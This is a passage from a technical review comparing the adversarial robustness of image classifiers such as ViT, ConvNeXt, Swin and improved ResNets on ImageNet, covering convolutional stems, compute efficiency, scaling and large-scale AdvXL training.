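|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 300 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 4.0 |
| ViT-M | 50 | 47.2 | 48.8 | 1.6 |
| ViT-B | 50 | 50.0 | 52.6 | 2.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 300 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 1.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 48.6 | 49.5 | 0.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 52.3 | 52.4 | 0.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 50 | 54.3 | 54.4 | 0.0 |

ViT-M is a medium-size ViT with 39 million parameters. The convolutional stem adds between 1.6 and 4.0 points to the isotropic networks and at most 0.9 to the hierarchical ones. Singh and colleagues also tested the reverse change on InternImage-T, a hierarchical network that normally has a convolutional stem. Its robust accuracy stayed at 47.0% when they replaced that stem with a patch stem.

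The networks with a convolutional stem had up to 100 extra epochs of ordinary training, since no public weights existed for them. This can't fully explain their advantage, because the stem also added 2.6 points for ViT-S and 1.8 for the isotropic ConvNeXt-S when adversarial training began from random weights.

A more likely reason is that the four-layer stem is a small hierarchical network placed in front of an isotropic one. ConvNeXt has less to gain from it because the rest of the network already shrinks the grid in steps. Singh and colleagues' trials of other stems for ViT-S support this. After a short training run, the network reached 39.2% with the patch stem and 43.3% with a stem that halved the grid four times. Another four-convolution stem, with overlapping filters, shrank the grid fourfold in each of its first two convolutions and reached only 39.3%, so overlap alone was not enough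 to produce the gain.

With convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-T's lead over ViT-S falls from 4.6 points to 1.4. At size B, the lead falls from 4.3 points to 1.8 after 50 epochs of training, and it is 1.5 after 250. Much of ConvNeXt's apparent advantage over ViT therefore comes from how the network first divides the image, and a ViT can use a convolutional stem with 2% to 8% more computation.

ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt-S no longer tie when both have the convolutional stem. ViT-S leads by 2.2 points, or 109 images, which is about twice the standard error. It also leads by 0.9 points when both are trained from random weights. Perhaps attention makes better use of features that convolutions have already extracted. If so, attention might also have a small edge in hierarchical networks, which would fit Swin's narrow lead in ARES-Bench. But the evidence comes from one pair of small networks,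 and neither study trained a Swin with a convolutional stem.

### The features that ARES-Bench credits

Liu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for their results. In their introduction, they attribute Swin's advantage to its hierarchical architecture "with the self-attention mechanism", which they say lets adversarial training concentrate on global features. In their discussion and conclusions, they say that patchified input, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalization layers are essential "rather than the self-attention mechanism".

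The later explanation fits the ConvNeXt and Swin scores better, since ConvNeXt has no attention and comes close to Swin at every size. But ARES-Bench has no pair of adversarially trained networks that differ only in attention or only in one of the listed features. Its ConvNeXts and ResNets also differ in depthwise convolution, the inverted bottleneck, the type of normalization, the activation function and the training recipe, and any of these could explain the difference in their scores.

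In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the listed features directly on a different network. They trained more than 150 models on ImageNet, most of them versions of ResNet-50 with a single change. To make this many runs feasible, they used Fast-AT, a 15-epoch form of adversarial training with a one-step attack. They measured robust accuracy with ten-step PGD on all 50,000 validation images, so their scores are comparable with one another but not with AutoAttack results. The plain ResNet-50 scored 30.43%.

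The next table compares their results with the gains in clean accuracy that Liu, Mao and colleagues measured while turning ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt.

| Change | Ordinary training, clean accuracy (points) | Adversarial training of ResNet-50, robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4x4 patch stem | +0.15 | +1.25 |
| 7x7 filters instead of 3x3 | +0.65 | +4.24 |
| One activation per block instead of three | +0.65 | −2.28 to −8.19 |
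| Fewer normalization layers | +0.14 | −0.84 to +1.18 |
| GELU instead of ReLU | +0.05 | +2.69 |

The ranges arise because Peng and colleagues tried each possible position in the block. For normalization, the range covers removing one of three layers.

This test supports only part of the explanation from ARES-Bench. Reducing the number of activations was clearly harmful. In a ResNet block, two convolutions with no activation between them amount to a single linear operation, so the block loses some of the capacity that adversarial training needs. ConvNeXt probably avoids this harm with only one activation because that activation is placed where the block is four times as wide.

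The large gain from 7x7 filters is also misleading, because in a ResNet they triple the number of parameters, from 26 to 76 million. When Peng and colleagues enlarged an improved ResNet to about 46 million parameters, 5x5 filters gave 41.00% robust accuracy, extra channels 41.43% and extra blocks 42.06%. When they widened the filters' reach by spacing the weights apart, which adds no parameters, robust accuracy fell by 2 points or more. Large filters may still be worthwhile in ConvNeXt, where enlarging the filters in its depthwise convolutions adds very few parameters, but the ResNet experiments can't show whether they are.

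The patch stem helped only in comparison with ResNet's original first layers, a 7x7 convolution followed by max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Keeping the convolution but replacing the pooling with a learned reduction of the grid later in the network helped twice as much, reaching 33.08%. Singh and colleagues also found ConvNeXt at least as robust without patches. Cutting the image into patches is therefore unlikely to explain ConvNeXt's robustness.

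The list in ARES-Bench omits GELU, but in adversarial training GELU gave a larger gain than the patch stem or the removal of any normalization layer. It had made no detectable difference to clean accuracy in ordinary training, so a feature's effect in one kind of training is evidently a poor predictor of its effect in the other.

Fast-AT is a weak basis for some of these conclusions, because a design can fail under its one-step attack but work when trained with a slightly stronger one. When Peng and colleagues gave ResNet-50's first convolution a 3x3 or 5x5 filter, robust accuracy fell below 1% because the network overfitted to the one-step attack. Singh and colleagues built their successful stems from 3x3 convolutions and trained them with two attack steps.

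Peng and colleagues also ran Fast-AT on ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, which scored 10.51% and 18.49%, far below ResNet-50. They attribute the low scores to the optimizer and learning rate, since both networks normally train with AdamW and a much lower learning rate. The training setup biases this comparison against ConvNeXt and Swin, whereas in ARES-Bench the ResNets had the less suitable training.

### How far an improved ResNet gets

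A second paper from the same group, *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), combined the useful changes, adding four of them to ResNet-50 in turn while keeping the number of parameters at about 26 million. The group trained each version three times with Fast-AT and tested each run three times.

| Change, each added to those above it | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, 10-step PGD (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
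|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.05 | 30.59 | 0.15 |
| More blocks, fewer channels | 57.85 | 33.87 | 0.10 |
| Wider stem without max pooling | 58.00 | 34.90 | 0.31 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 60.22 | 36.43 | 0.17 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 62.02 | 39.65 | 0.27 |

All four gains are several times the variation between runs. ARES-Bench did not repeat any Swin or ConvNeXt runs, but the standard deviations here suggest how much those results might vary. If each network varied by 0.3 points, the difference between two of them would vary by about 0.4, so Swin-B's lead of 0.34 points would be within the noise and Swin-L's lead of 1.08 probably would not. Larger networks trained for longer could vary more or less than this.

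The first change follows from a search over randomly generated networks. For a network with $n$ stages, where stage $i$ has $D_i$ blocks and its 3x3 convolutions have $W_i$ channels, Peng and colleagues computed

$$\text{width-depth ratio} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}.$$

The most robust networks had width-to-depth ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32, and the improved version, with 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in its four stages, has a ratio of 9. But the rule does not explain why ConvNeXt is robust. ConvNeXt-T has 3, 3 and 9 blocks of 96, 192 and 384 channels in its first three stages, which gives a ratio of 46, further from the recommended range than ResNet-50. Adding channels to a depthwise convolution takes much less computation than adding them to an ordinary one, so a rule found on ordinary convolutions may not apply to ConvNeXt.

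Squeeze-and-excitation is a small addition to each block. It averages every channel over the whole grid, feeds the averages through two small layers, and uses the result to strengthen or weaken each channel. An earlier study found that it reduced robustness on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues got a different result and traced the difference to how much the small layers compress the averages. On a WideResNet for CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 48.38% to 49.13% with fourfold compression and fell to 47.44% with 64-fold compression.

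The change of activation function gave nearly as much as the change of depth and width. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. SiLU is a smooth alternative:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

With ReLU, a tiny change to the image can switch a unit on or off, abruptly changing the gradient. The usual explanation for the gains from GELU and SiLU is that their smoother gradients should make both the training attack and the weight updates more reliable. Consistent with this, replacing only the ReLU activations raised ResNet-50 by about 2.5 points with GELU and 3.5 with SiLU. The ResNet-50 that matched a small ViT in Bai and colleagues' comparison also used GELU, so it already had one of ConvNeXt's features.

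The benefit of smooth activations such as SiLU can depend on how weight decay is applied. *Robust Principles* discusses an earlier study that found them better than ReLU only when weight decay excluded the scale and shift parameters of batch normalization. Peng and colleagues regard this exclusion as correct practice and found smooth activations better throughout.

Peng and colleagues then trained their designs at three sizes with a full multi-step attack and tested them with AutoAttack. RaWideResNet is the largest.

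| Original network | Robust accuracy (%) | Improved version (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.96 | 44.14 | 9.18 |
| ResNet-101 | 39.78 | 46.26 | 6.48 |
| WideResNet-101-2 | 42.00 | 48.94 | 6.94 |

The three RobArch networks in the earlier paper have exactly the same clean and robust accuracies as these improved versions, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The smallest RobArch used the same training settings as the plain ResNet-50, so its 9.18-point gain comes mostly from its architecture, though it also needs about 50% more operations per image.

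*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) similarly found that, on smaller images, many improvements to residual blocks developed for ordinary training also help under adversarial training, some after minor modification. That study covered only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Architecture seems to matter more on ImageNet than on these datasets, where the designs of Peng and colleagues mostly gain 1 to 3 points.

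These results show that a convolutional network can get most of ConvNeXt's robustness advantage over ResNet-50 without copying ConvNeXt's block. ConvNeXt-T with the full recipe leads the plain ResNet-50 by 13.6 points. The improved ResNet-50 closes 9.2 points of that gap while keeping ordinary 3x3 convolutions, batch normalization and a ResNet recipe. It also matches the ConvNeXt-T that Debenedetti and colleagues trained with their light recipe, which reached 44.4%.

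### The untried ResNet run

The remaining 4.5-point gap is between the improved ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt-T trained for 300 epochs with a warm start and heavy augmentation. Those training changes added 11.5 points to ConvNeXt-T, but none of these studies applied all of them to a ResNet. The most informative missing experiment is therefore a plain ResNet-50 trained with the full modern recipe.

ResNet-50 needs slightly fewer operations per image than ConvNeXt-T, so adversarially training it for 300 epochs with two attack steps would take about as much computation as a run that Singh and colleagues have already done. Weights from ordinary training with modern settings would be a good starting point.

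If the plain ResNet-50 stayed near 35%, its architecture would be the limit, and the large gaps in ARES-Bench would be roughly right. A score in the mid-40s would mean most of its deficit had come from poor training. The improved ResNet-50 should receive the same training. If it reached 48% or 49%, ConvNeXt's block would have no demonstrated advantage at this size.

The optimizer and learning rate would need a short search for each network. ConvNeXt-T scored only 10.51% under Fast-AT, which shows how poorly a network can do when trained with another family's settings. Similarly, a ResNet's failure with ConvNeXt's exact settings would be weak evidence of how robust a ResNet can become.

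## Robust accuracy per unit of compute

Some of the networks compared so far need eight times as many operations per image as others. Larger networks are usually more robust, so a comparison of architectures should hold compute fixed. The result then depends on how one measures compute.

### Operations, training compute and speed

Inference GFLOPs, the billions of multiply-adds per image, depend only on the architecture and the image size. Anyone can reproduce the count, and most papers report it. Some papers count the multiplication and the addition separately, which doubles the figure.

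Training compute is the number of operations in a whole training run, so it depends on the recipe as well as the network. Speed is the number of images processed per second on a particular GPU. It also depends on hardware and software, because GPUs run some operations much more efficiently than others.

Robust accuracy divided by GFLOPs is a misleading measure of efficiency. It favours small networks because each further doubling of compute adds only a few points of robust accuracy. ResNet-50 reaches 35.5% with 4.1 GFLOPs, or 8.7 points per GFLOP. Swin-L reaches 59.6% with 34.5 GFLOPs, or only 1.7 points per GFLOP, although it is 24 points more robust. A program that gave every image the same label would have a higher ratio than both, since it would be right about 0.1% of the time, even under attack, with almost no compute. It is more useful to compare the robust accuracy of networks with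 similar GFLOPs, or the GFLOPs each design needs to reach the same robust accuracy.

### Networks with similar GFLOPs

The table groups networks by inference cost. All scores are for the RobustBench images at 224 by 224 pixels. Singh and colleagues list the GFLOPs of the smaller networks, and Liu, Mao and colleagues list those of the two size-L networks. RobArch-L is the largest of the improved ResNets that Peng and colleagues designed.

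| Network | GFLOPs | Training passes per image | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 200 | 35.5 |
| XCiT-S12 | 4.8 | 220 | 41.8 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 5.0 | 900 | 48.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 4.6 | 900 | 49.5 |
| XCiT-L12 | 19.0 | 330 | 47.6 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 17.9 | 750 | 54.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 15.4 | 1,200 | 55.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 16.0 | 750 | 56.1 |
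| Swin-B | 15.5 | 1,200 | 56.2 |
| RobArch-L | 25.7 | 400 | 48.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 34.4 | 1,200 | 58.5 |
| Swin-L | 34.5 | 1,200 | 59.6 |

The figure of 330 passes for XCiT-L12 assumes two attack steps, as its developers report, where Singh and colleagues list one.

Among networks of about 4 to 5 GFLOPs, robust accuracy ranges over 14 points. Much of that range comes from training, because the ResNet and the XCiT had less than a quarter as many training passes as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S. ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy is 1.4 points higher than ViT-S's, with the same number of passes and 8% fewer operations.

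At roughly 15 to 19 GFLOPs, Swin-B and the two versions of ConvNeXt-B are within 0.4 points of one another in robust accuracy and use almost the same number of operations. Swin and ConvNeXt therefore show no measurable difference in robust accuracy per operation at this size. ViT-B is 1.5 points behind the ConvNeXt-B with the same kind of stem and needs 12% more operations.

Comparing compute at similar robust accuracy gives much larger differences. ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem is at least as robust as RobArch-L and XCiT-L12, which need 5.6 and 4.1 times as many operations per image. It also took less compute to train than either, even counting the ordinary training that produced its starting weights. The lower compute reflects a better training recipe as well as a better network.

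### Returns to a larger network

To compare the benefit of size across steps of different length, one can divide the gain in robust accuracy by the number of doublings in GFLOPs. For two networks with robust accuracies $R_1$ and $R_2$ and costs $F_1$ and $F_2$,

$$\text{points per doubling} = \frac{R_2-R_1}{\log_2(F_2/F_1)} .$$

Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt and ViT at three sizes for 50 epochs each, and ARES-Bench adds the step from B to L.

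| Step | GFLOPs | Robust accuracy (%) | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T to S, convolutional stem | 4.6 to 8.8 | 47.5 to 52.4 | 5.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S to B, convolutional stem | 8.8 to 16.0 | 52.4 to 54.4 | 2.3 |
| ViT-S to M, convolutional stem | 5.0 to 8.4 | 44.0 to 48.8 | 6.4 |
| ViT-M to B, convolutional stem | 8.4 to 17.9 | 48.8 to 52.6 | 3.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B to L, ARES-Bench | 15.4 to 34.4 | 55.8 to 58.5 | 2.3 |
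| Swin-B to L, ARES-Bench | 15.5 to 34.5 | 56.2 to 59.6 | 2.9 |

For both ConvNeXt and ViT, the first step up in compute improves robust accuracy about twice as much as the second. Each estimate has a standard error of roughly one point, but the gains shrink in the same way for both designs. After that, the gain seems to hold at two to three points per doubling of compute, up to 34 GFLOPs.

ViT gains more from size than ConvNeXt does. ConvNeXt's lead over ViT after 50 epochs falls from 3.5 points at the smallest size to 1.8 at size B, so comparing small networks overstates ConvNeXt's advantage at larger sizes. Swin also gains 0.7 points more than ConvNeXt from B to L, but that difference is well within the noise.

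At 2.3 points per doubling, Swin-L's lead of 1.08 points over ConvNeXt-L equals the expected gain from making ConvNeXt about 40% larger. Swin-B's lead of 0.34 points over the ARES-Bench ConvNeXt-B equals the expected gain from making ConvNeXt about 11% larger.

### The cost of training

A common estimate is that one training pass takes three times as many operations as classifying an image. The forward pass accounts for one part, and the backward pass for two, because it computes gradients for the intermediate values and for the weights. With $k$ attack steps and 1.28 million images,

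$$\text{training compute} \approx \text{epochs} \times (k+1) \times 1.28\times10^{6} \times 3 \times \text{operations per image}.$$

This is an upper estimate, because an attack step needs the gradient with respect to the image but not the weights (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). Its backward pass can therefore take about as much compute as one forward pass instead of two. An epoch then takes the compute of $2k+3$ forward passes per image instead of $3k+3$, or 7 instead of 9 for two attack steps.

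The next table applies both estimates to the two ConvNeXt-B recipes of 2023. Compute is in units of $10^{19}$ multiply-adds.

| | ConvNeXt-B, ARES-Bench | ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs, attack steps | 300, 3 | 250, 2 |
| Passes per image | 1,200 | 750 |
| Adversarial training, upper estimate | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Adversarial training, cheaper attack steps | 5.3 | 3.6 |
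| Ordinary training beforehand | none stated | 2.1 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 55.82 | 56.14 |

Singh and colleagues got the same robust accuracy with about a third less adversarial training. But their network started from weights already given 300 epochs of ordinary training, plus 50 more after they added the new stem. Including that work, the two recipes' totals are 6.7 and 7.1 on the upper estimate, and 5.7 and 5.3 on the lower one. From scratch, the recipes therefore need about the same compute. Most users can download the starting weights, so the warm start saves them compute.

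Training compute can also go into a larger network or a longer schedule. The next table compares these options for ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem, trained with two attack steps. It uses the same units and the upper estimate.

| Network | Epochs | Adversarial training | Including ordinary training | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 47.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 49.5 |
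| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 52.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 50 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 54.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 250 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 56.1 |

ConvNeXt-S after 50 epochs is 3 points more robust than ConvNeXt-T after 300, and it took less compute to train, even counting the ordinary training. Doubling the number of epochs adds about 0.8 points for both ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-B, while doubling the size of the network adds at least 2. A developer limited mainly by training compute is better off training a larger network for a shorter time. Longer training makes more sense when the limit is the compute needed to run the network, which doesn't increase with the number of epochs.

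### Scaling studies on small images

No study has fitted a scaling law for ConvNeXt and Swin under adversarial training on ImageNet. The closest evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where the usual attack radius is 8/255.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets there. They varied the size of the network, the number of attack steps, the loss, the activation function, the number of epochs and the use of synthetic images. They then split the range of training compute into 19 intervals, took the most robust network in each, and fitted

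$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{training compute})^{\alpha} .$$

The fitted exponent $\alpha$ was 0.01, so doubling the compute multiplies robust accuracy by $2^{0.01}$, which would raise 60% to only 60.4%. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues conclude that adding compute alone is an ineffective way to improve robustness.

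The same calculation gives a much larger exponent for ConvNeXt on ImageNet when the extra compute goes into a larger model. From ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B at 50 epochs, compute rises 3.5-fold and robust accuracy rises from 47.5% to 54.4%, an exponent of about 0.11. When the extra compute goes into more epochs, the exponent is only about 0.02, close to the CIFAR-10 result. One likely reason is that even the smallest WideResNet in the CIFAR-10 study had 36 million parameters for 50,000 real training images, so model size probably did not limit robust accuracy. The fitted line also combines useful ways of using compute with wasteful ones, such as extra attack steps.

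The CIFAR-10 fit also has weaknesses. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues reached 59.92% robust accuracy with the settings of an earlier published network, compared with 63.58% in the original paper, and could not explain the gap. That difference is larger than the gain their formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. They ran each setting only once and considered ImageNet too compute-intensive.

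Bartoldson and colleagues studied how to divide a training budget between a larger network and more images. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, almost all of which each network saw only once. For the highest-quality images, they modelled the loss as

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E ,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and $E$ the loss that remains however large both become. The two exponents are nearly equal, so the best use of extra compute is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate.

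By this rule, one of the most robust earlier CIFAR-10 networks, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same budget on a network with 79 million parameters. In Croce and colleagues' list, the smaller network has a robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that a network half the best size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss.

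That trade looks much better than the one on ImageNet, where training ConvNeXt-T for six times as many epochs did not bring it up to the level of ConvNeXt-S. This is probably because an extra epoch on ImageNet repeats the same 1.28 million images, although with new distortions and attacks, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks kept receiving new images. Bartoldson and colleagues say their rule should be tested more widely, for example with ViTs on ImageNet.

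Their model also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, and that approaching this limit would take about $10^{30}$ operations. People would have scored about the same on the attacked images, because some of the attacks had changed what the picture seemed to show. This limit should not be applied to ImageNet, where the images are larger and the attack radius is half as big.

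### Higher resolution at test time

A network trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels can also classify larger versions of them. A convolutional network's compute grows with the number of pixels, so images of 256 by 256 pixels take 31% more. It is not obvious that larger images should help against attacks, because the attacker can still change each colour value by at most 4 but now has 196,608 values to change instead of 150,528.

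Singh and colleagues nevertheless found a gain. The table shows their ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, without any further training.

| Side in pixels | Cost relative to 224 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 4/255 (%) | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.73 | 74.1 | 53.0 | 29.5 |
| 224 | 1.00 | 75.9 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| 256 | 1.31 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 31.0 |
| 288 | 1.65 | 77.7 | 57.2 | 29.8 |
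| 320 | 2.04 | 77.2 | 56.6 | 27.9 |

At the training radius, robust accuracy is highest at 256 pixels, 1.2 points higher than at the standard 224. Above 256 pixels, added resolution helps the attacker more than the network. At the larger radius, this begins at a lower resolution, and robust accuracy is 2.5 points lower at 320 pixels than at 224.

The effect does not depend on convolution. All eight networks that Singh and colleagues tested did best at 256 or 288 pixels, with gains of 0.2 to 2.2 points. ViT-B with a convolutional stem rose from 54.7% to 55.8%, even though a ViT must interpolate its position embeddings to fit the larger grid.

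For ConvNeXt-B, raising the resolution uses inference compute about as well as enlarging the network. At a rate of 2.3 points per doubling of operations, a network with 31% more operations would gain about 0.9 points, and it would need a new training run. For ConvNeXt-T, a larger network is the better choice. At 288 pixels, ConvNeXt-T reaches 50.8% robust accuracy with about 7.6 GFLOPs, while ConvNeXt-S reaches 52.4% with 8.8 GFLOPs after a much shorter adversarial training run.

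ConvNeXt-B at 256 pixels is 1.1 points more robust than Swin-B at 224. This is weak evidence about the architectures, because Singh and colleagues did not test Swin at higher resolution, where it might gain just as much. Changing the resolution is less convenient with Swin, however. At 224 pixels, the sides of all its grids are multiples of its window size, 7. At 256 pixels, the sides are 64, 32, 16 and 8, so Swin needs padding or a different window size.

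### Measured speed and memory

Swin and ConvNeXt have nearly equal GFLOPs at every size, but they do not always run equally fast. Liu, Mao and colleagues measured how many images per second each classifies on Nvidia's V100 and newer A100 GPUs. Their networks were not adversarially trained, but adversarial training changes only the values of the weights, so a robust network of the same design should run at the same speed.

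| Size | ConvNeXt, V100 | Swin, V100 | ConvNeXt, A100 | Swin, A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 775 | 758 | 1,944 | 1,326 |
| S | 447 | 437 | 1,275 | 857 |
| B | 292 | 287 | 969 | 663 |
| L | 147 | 145 | 612 | 436 |
| B, 384 pixels | 96 | 85 | 337 | 243 |

ConvNeXt is only 1% to 2% faster than Swin on the V100 at the standard resolution, but 40% to 49% faster on the A100. The A100 test used a faster, less precise number format and a memory layout that stores all channels of a position together, so the larger advantage comes from the software settings as well as the GPU. Liu, Mao and colleagues call the test preliminary. It dates from the time of PyTorch 1.10, and better code for windowed attention could have narrowed the gap since then.

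If the A100 figures hold, speed matters more than the small differences in robust accuracy. ConvNeXt-L is only 8% slower than Swin-B on the A100, and its robust accuracy is 2.3 points higher. A user limited by GPU time rather than memory would do better with ConvNeXt-L, even though it has more than twice as many parameters.

Swin-L has no such rival in ARES-Bench, but a larger ConvNeXt exists. ConvNeXt-XL needs 60.9 GFLOPs and processes 424 images per second on the A100, almost as many as Swin-L. If robust accuracy kept rising by 2.3 points per doubling of GFLOPs, an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-XL would reach about 60.4%, compared with 59.6% for Swin-L. This extrapolates from a single step between two sizes, so it can't establish that ConvNeXt-XL would be more robust. But it does make Swin-L's lead at equal GFLOPs a poor guide to which design is better at equal speed. The argument doesn't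 apply to the V100, where the two designs are about equally fast.

ViT also compares better on measured speed. ViT-S processes 979 images per second on the V100, 26% more than ConvNeXt-T, with about the same GFLOPs. Convolutional stems would reduce that advantage to roughly 20%, judging by the operations they add. At 5.3 points per doubling, 20% corresponds to about 1.4 points, which equals ConvNeXt-T's lead over ViT-S when both have such stems.

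ResNets gain in the same way, because GPUs run their ordinary convolutions more efficiently than ConvNeXt's depthwise ones. Liu, Mao and colleagues compared the three networks inside an object detection system. At almost identical GFLOPs, the system processed 16.2 images per second with ResNet-50, 13.5 with ConvNeXt-T and 12.2 with Swin-T. ResNet-50's 20% speed advantage over ConvNeXt-T is far too small to make up for a 14-point deficit in robust accuracy, but it would matter if better training closed most of that deficit.

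Differences in memory are smaller. Training the same kind of detector took 17.4 GB per GPU with ConvNeXt-B and 18.5 GB with Swin-B. For image classification, the isotropic ConvNeXt-B needed 7.7 GB and ViT-B needed 9.1 GB. Adversarial training should not change these comparisons much, since the attack steps run one after another and can reuse the same memory.

The speed difference would also affect training time. If the speed of training passes were proportional to A100 inference speed, the 300-epoch recipe of Liu and colleagues would take about 1,600 to 2,100 GPU-hours for ConvNeXt-L and 2,200 to 2,900 for Swin-L. The lower figure in each range assumes the attack steps that take less compute. Real runs would also spend time loading images and passing data between GPUs, so the ratio between the two networks is more reliable than the hours.

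## Pre-training, more data and larger models

The near tie between Swin and ConvNeXt was measured on networks with at most about 200 million parameters, adversarially trained on 1.28 million images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues trained a ViT with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. It reached a robust accuracy of 71.0%, 11.4 points above the ARES-Bench Swin-L, even though ViT was clearly behind Swin and ConvNeXt in ARES-Bench. Either the ranking of architectures changes with scale, or ViT leads only because the other designs have not been trained at that scale.

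### Long cheap training, then short full-strength training

Wang and colleagues call their method AdvXL. It divides adversarial training into two stages.

1. Pre-train for a long time on shrunken images with a one-step attack. At 112 by 112 pixels, a ViT with 16-pixel patches processes 49 tokens instead of 196, so each pass takes about a quarter of the operations.
2. Fine-tune for a much shorter time on images of 224 by 224 pixels with a three-step attack.

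They tested these choices on a ViT-B trained on standard ImageNet-1K. The robust accuracies below are against 20-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvXL's default settings | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| Full-size images in pre-training | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| Full-size images with 75% of patches hidden in pre-training | 67.3 | 46.5 |
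| Three attack steps in pre-training | 71.8 | 52.5 |
| One attack step in fine-tuning | 75.0 | 50.6 |
| No fine-tuning | 68.5 | 39.3 |

Shrinking the images lowers robust accuracy by 2 points, while hiding patches lowers it by 8 for the same reduction in computation. The short fine-tuning stage adds 13 points. A stronger attack helps during fine-tuning but not during pre-training.

Web images come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL therefore uses the text half of a CLIP-style model, which turns each caption into a vector and stays fixed during training. The image network learns to give each attacked image a vector close to that of its own caption. For $n$ images with vectors $u_i$ and captions with vectors $v_i$, all of length 1, one part of the loss is

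$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)} ,$$

where $\tau$ is a learned scale. The other part has the same form, but matches each caption to the images. The attacker changes the pixels to raise the total.

### Returns to size and data under AdvXL

Wang and colleagues then varied the network, the data and the length of training. Their version of ImageNet-21K has about 13 million images, LAION-400M has 400 million captioned web images, and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion. Compute is in units of $10^{19}$ operations. They count each training pass as one forward pass, so their compute figures are about a third of the upper estimates given earlier for the ConvNeXt-B recipes.

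| Network | Data added to ImageNet-1K | Images processed (millions) | Compute | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 294 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | none | 294 | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | none | 294 | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 294 | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 827 | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 827 | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
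| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2,598 | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5,158 | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

On ImageNet-1K alone, moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H more than triples the compute but adds only 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, the same move adds 2.2 points. Larger networks evidently need more data, which makes the earlier extrapolation to a ConvNeXt-XL trained on ImageNet-1K look optimistic. More varied data also helps without longer training, since ViT-L gains 1.4 points from ImageNet-21K while processing the same number of images. The last two rows change too many things at once to show what each contributes.

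Wang and colleagues trained the largest networks for another short stage at 336 pixels, then tested them with AutoAttack on the RobustBench images. ViT-H reached 69.8% robust accuracy, and the billion-parameter ViT-g reached 71.0%. Both have a clean accuracy of 83.9%, 5 points above Swin-L.

By their count, training ViT-g took 12 times the compute of the ARES-Bench Swin-L. Running it takes roughly 580 GFLOPs per image, about 17 times as many as Swin-L needs, because its 14-pixel patches give 576 tokens at 336 pixels and each token passes through nearly all of the billion weights. The 11.4-point lead therefore shows what scale can achieve, but it isn't a comparison of architectures at equal compute.

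### ConvNeXt and Swin under the same method

Wang and colleagues did train ConvNeXt with AdvXL, at two scales.

| Training data and size | ViT, PGD-20 (%) | ConvNeXt, PGD-20 (%) | ConvNeXt's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, size B | 52.5 | 54.2 | 1.7 |
| With LAION-400M, size L | 62.2 | 58.5 | −3.7 |

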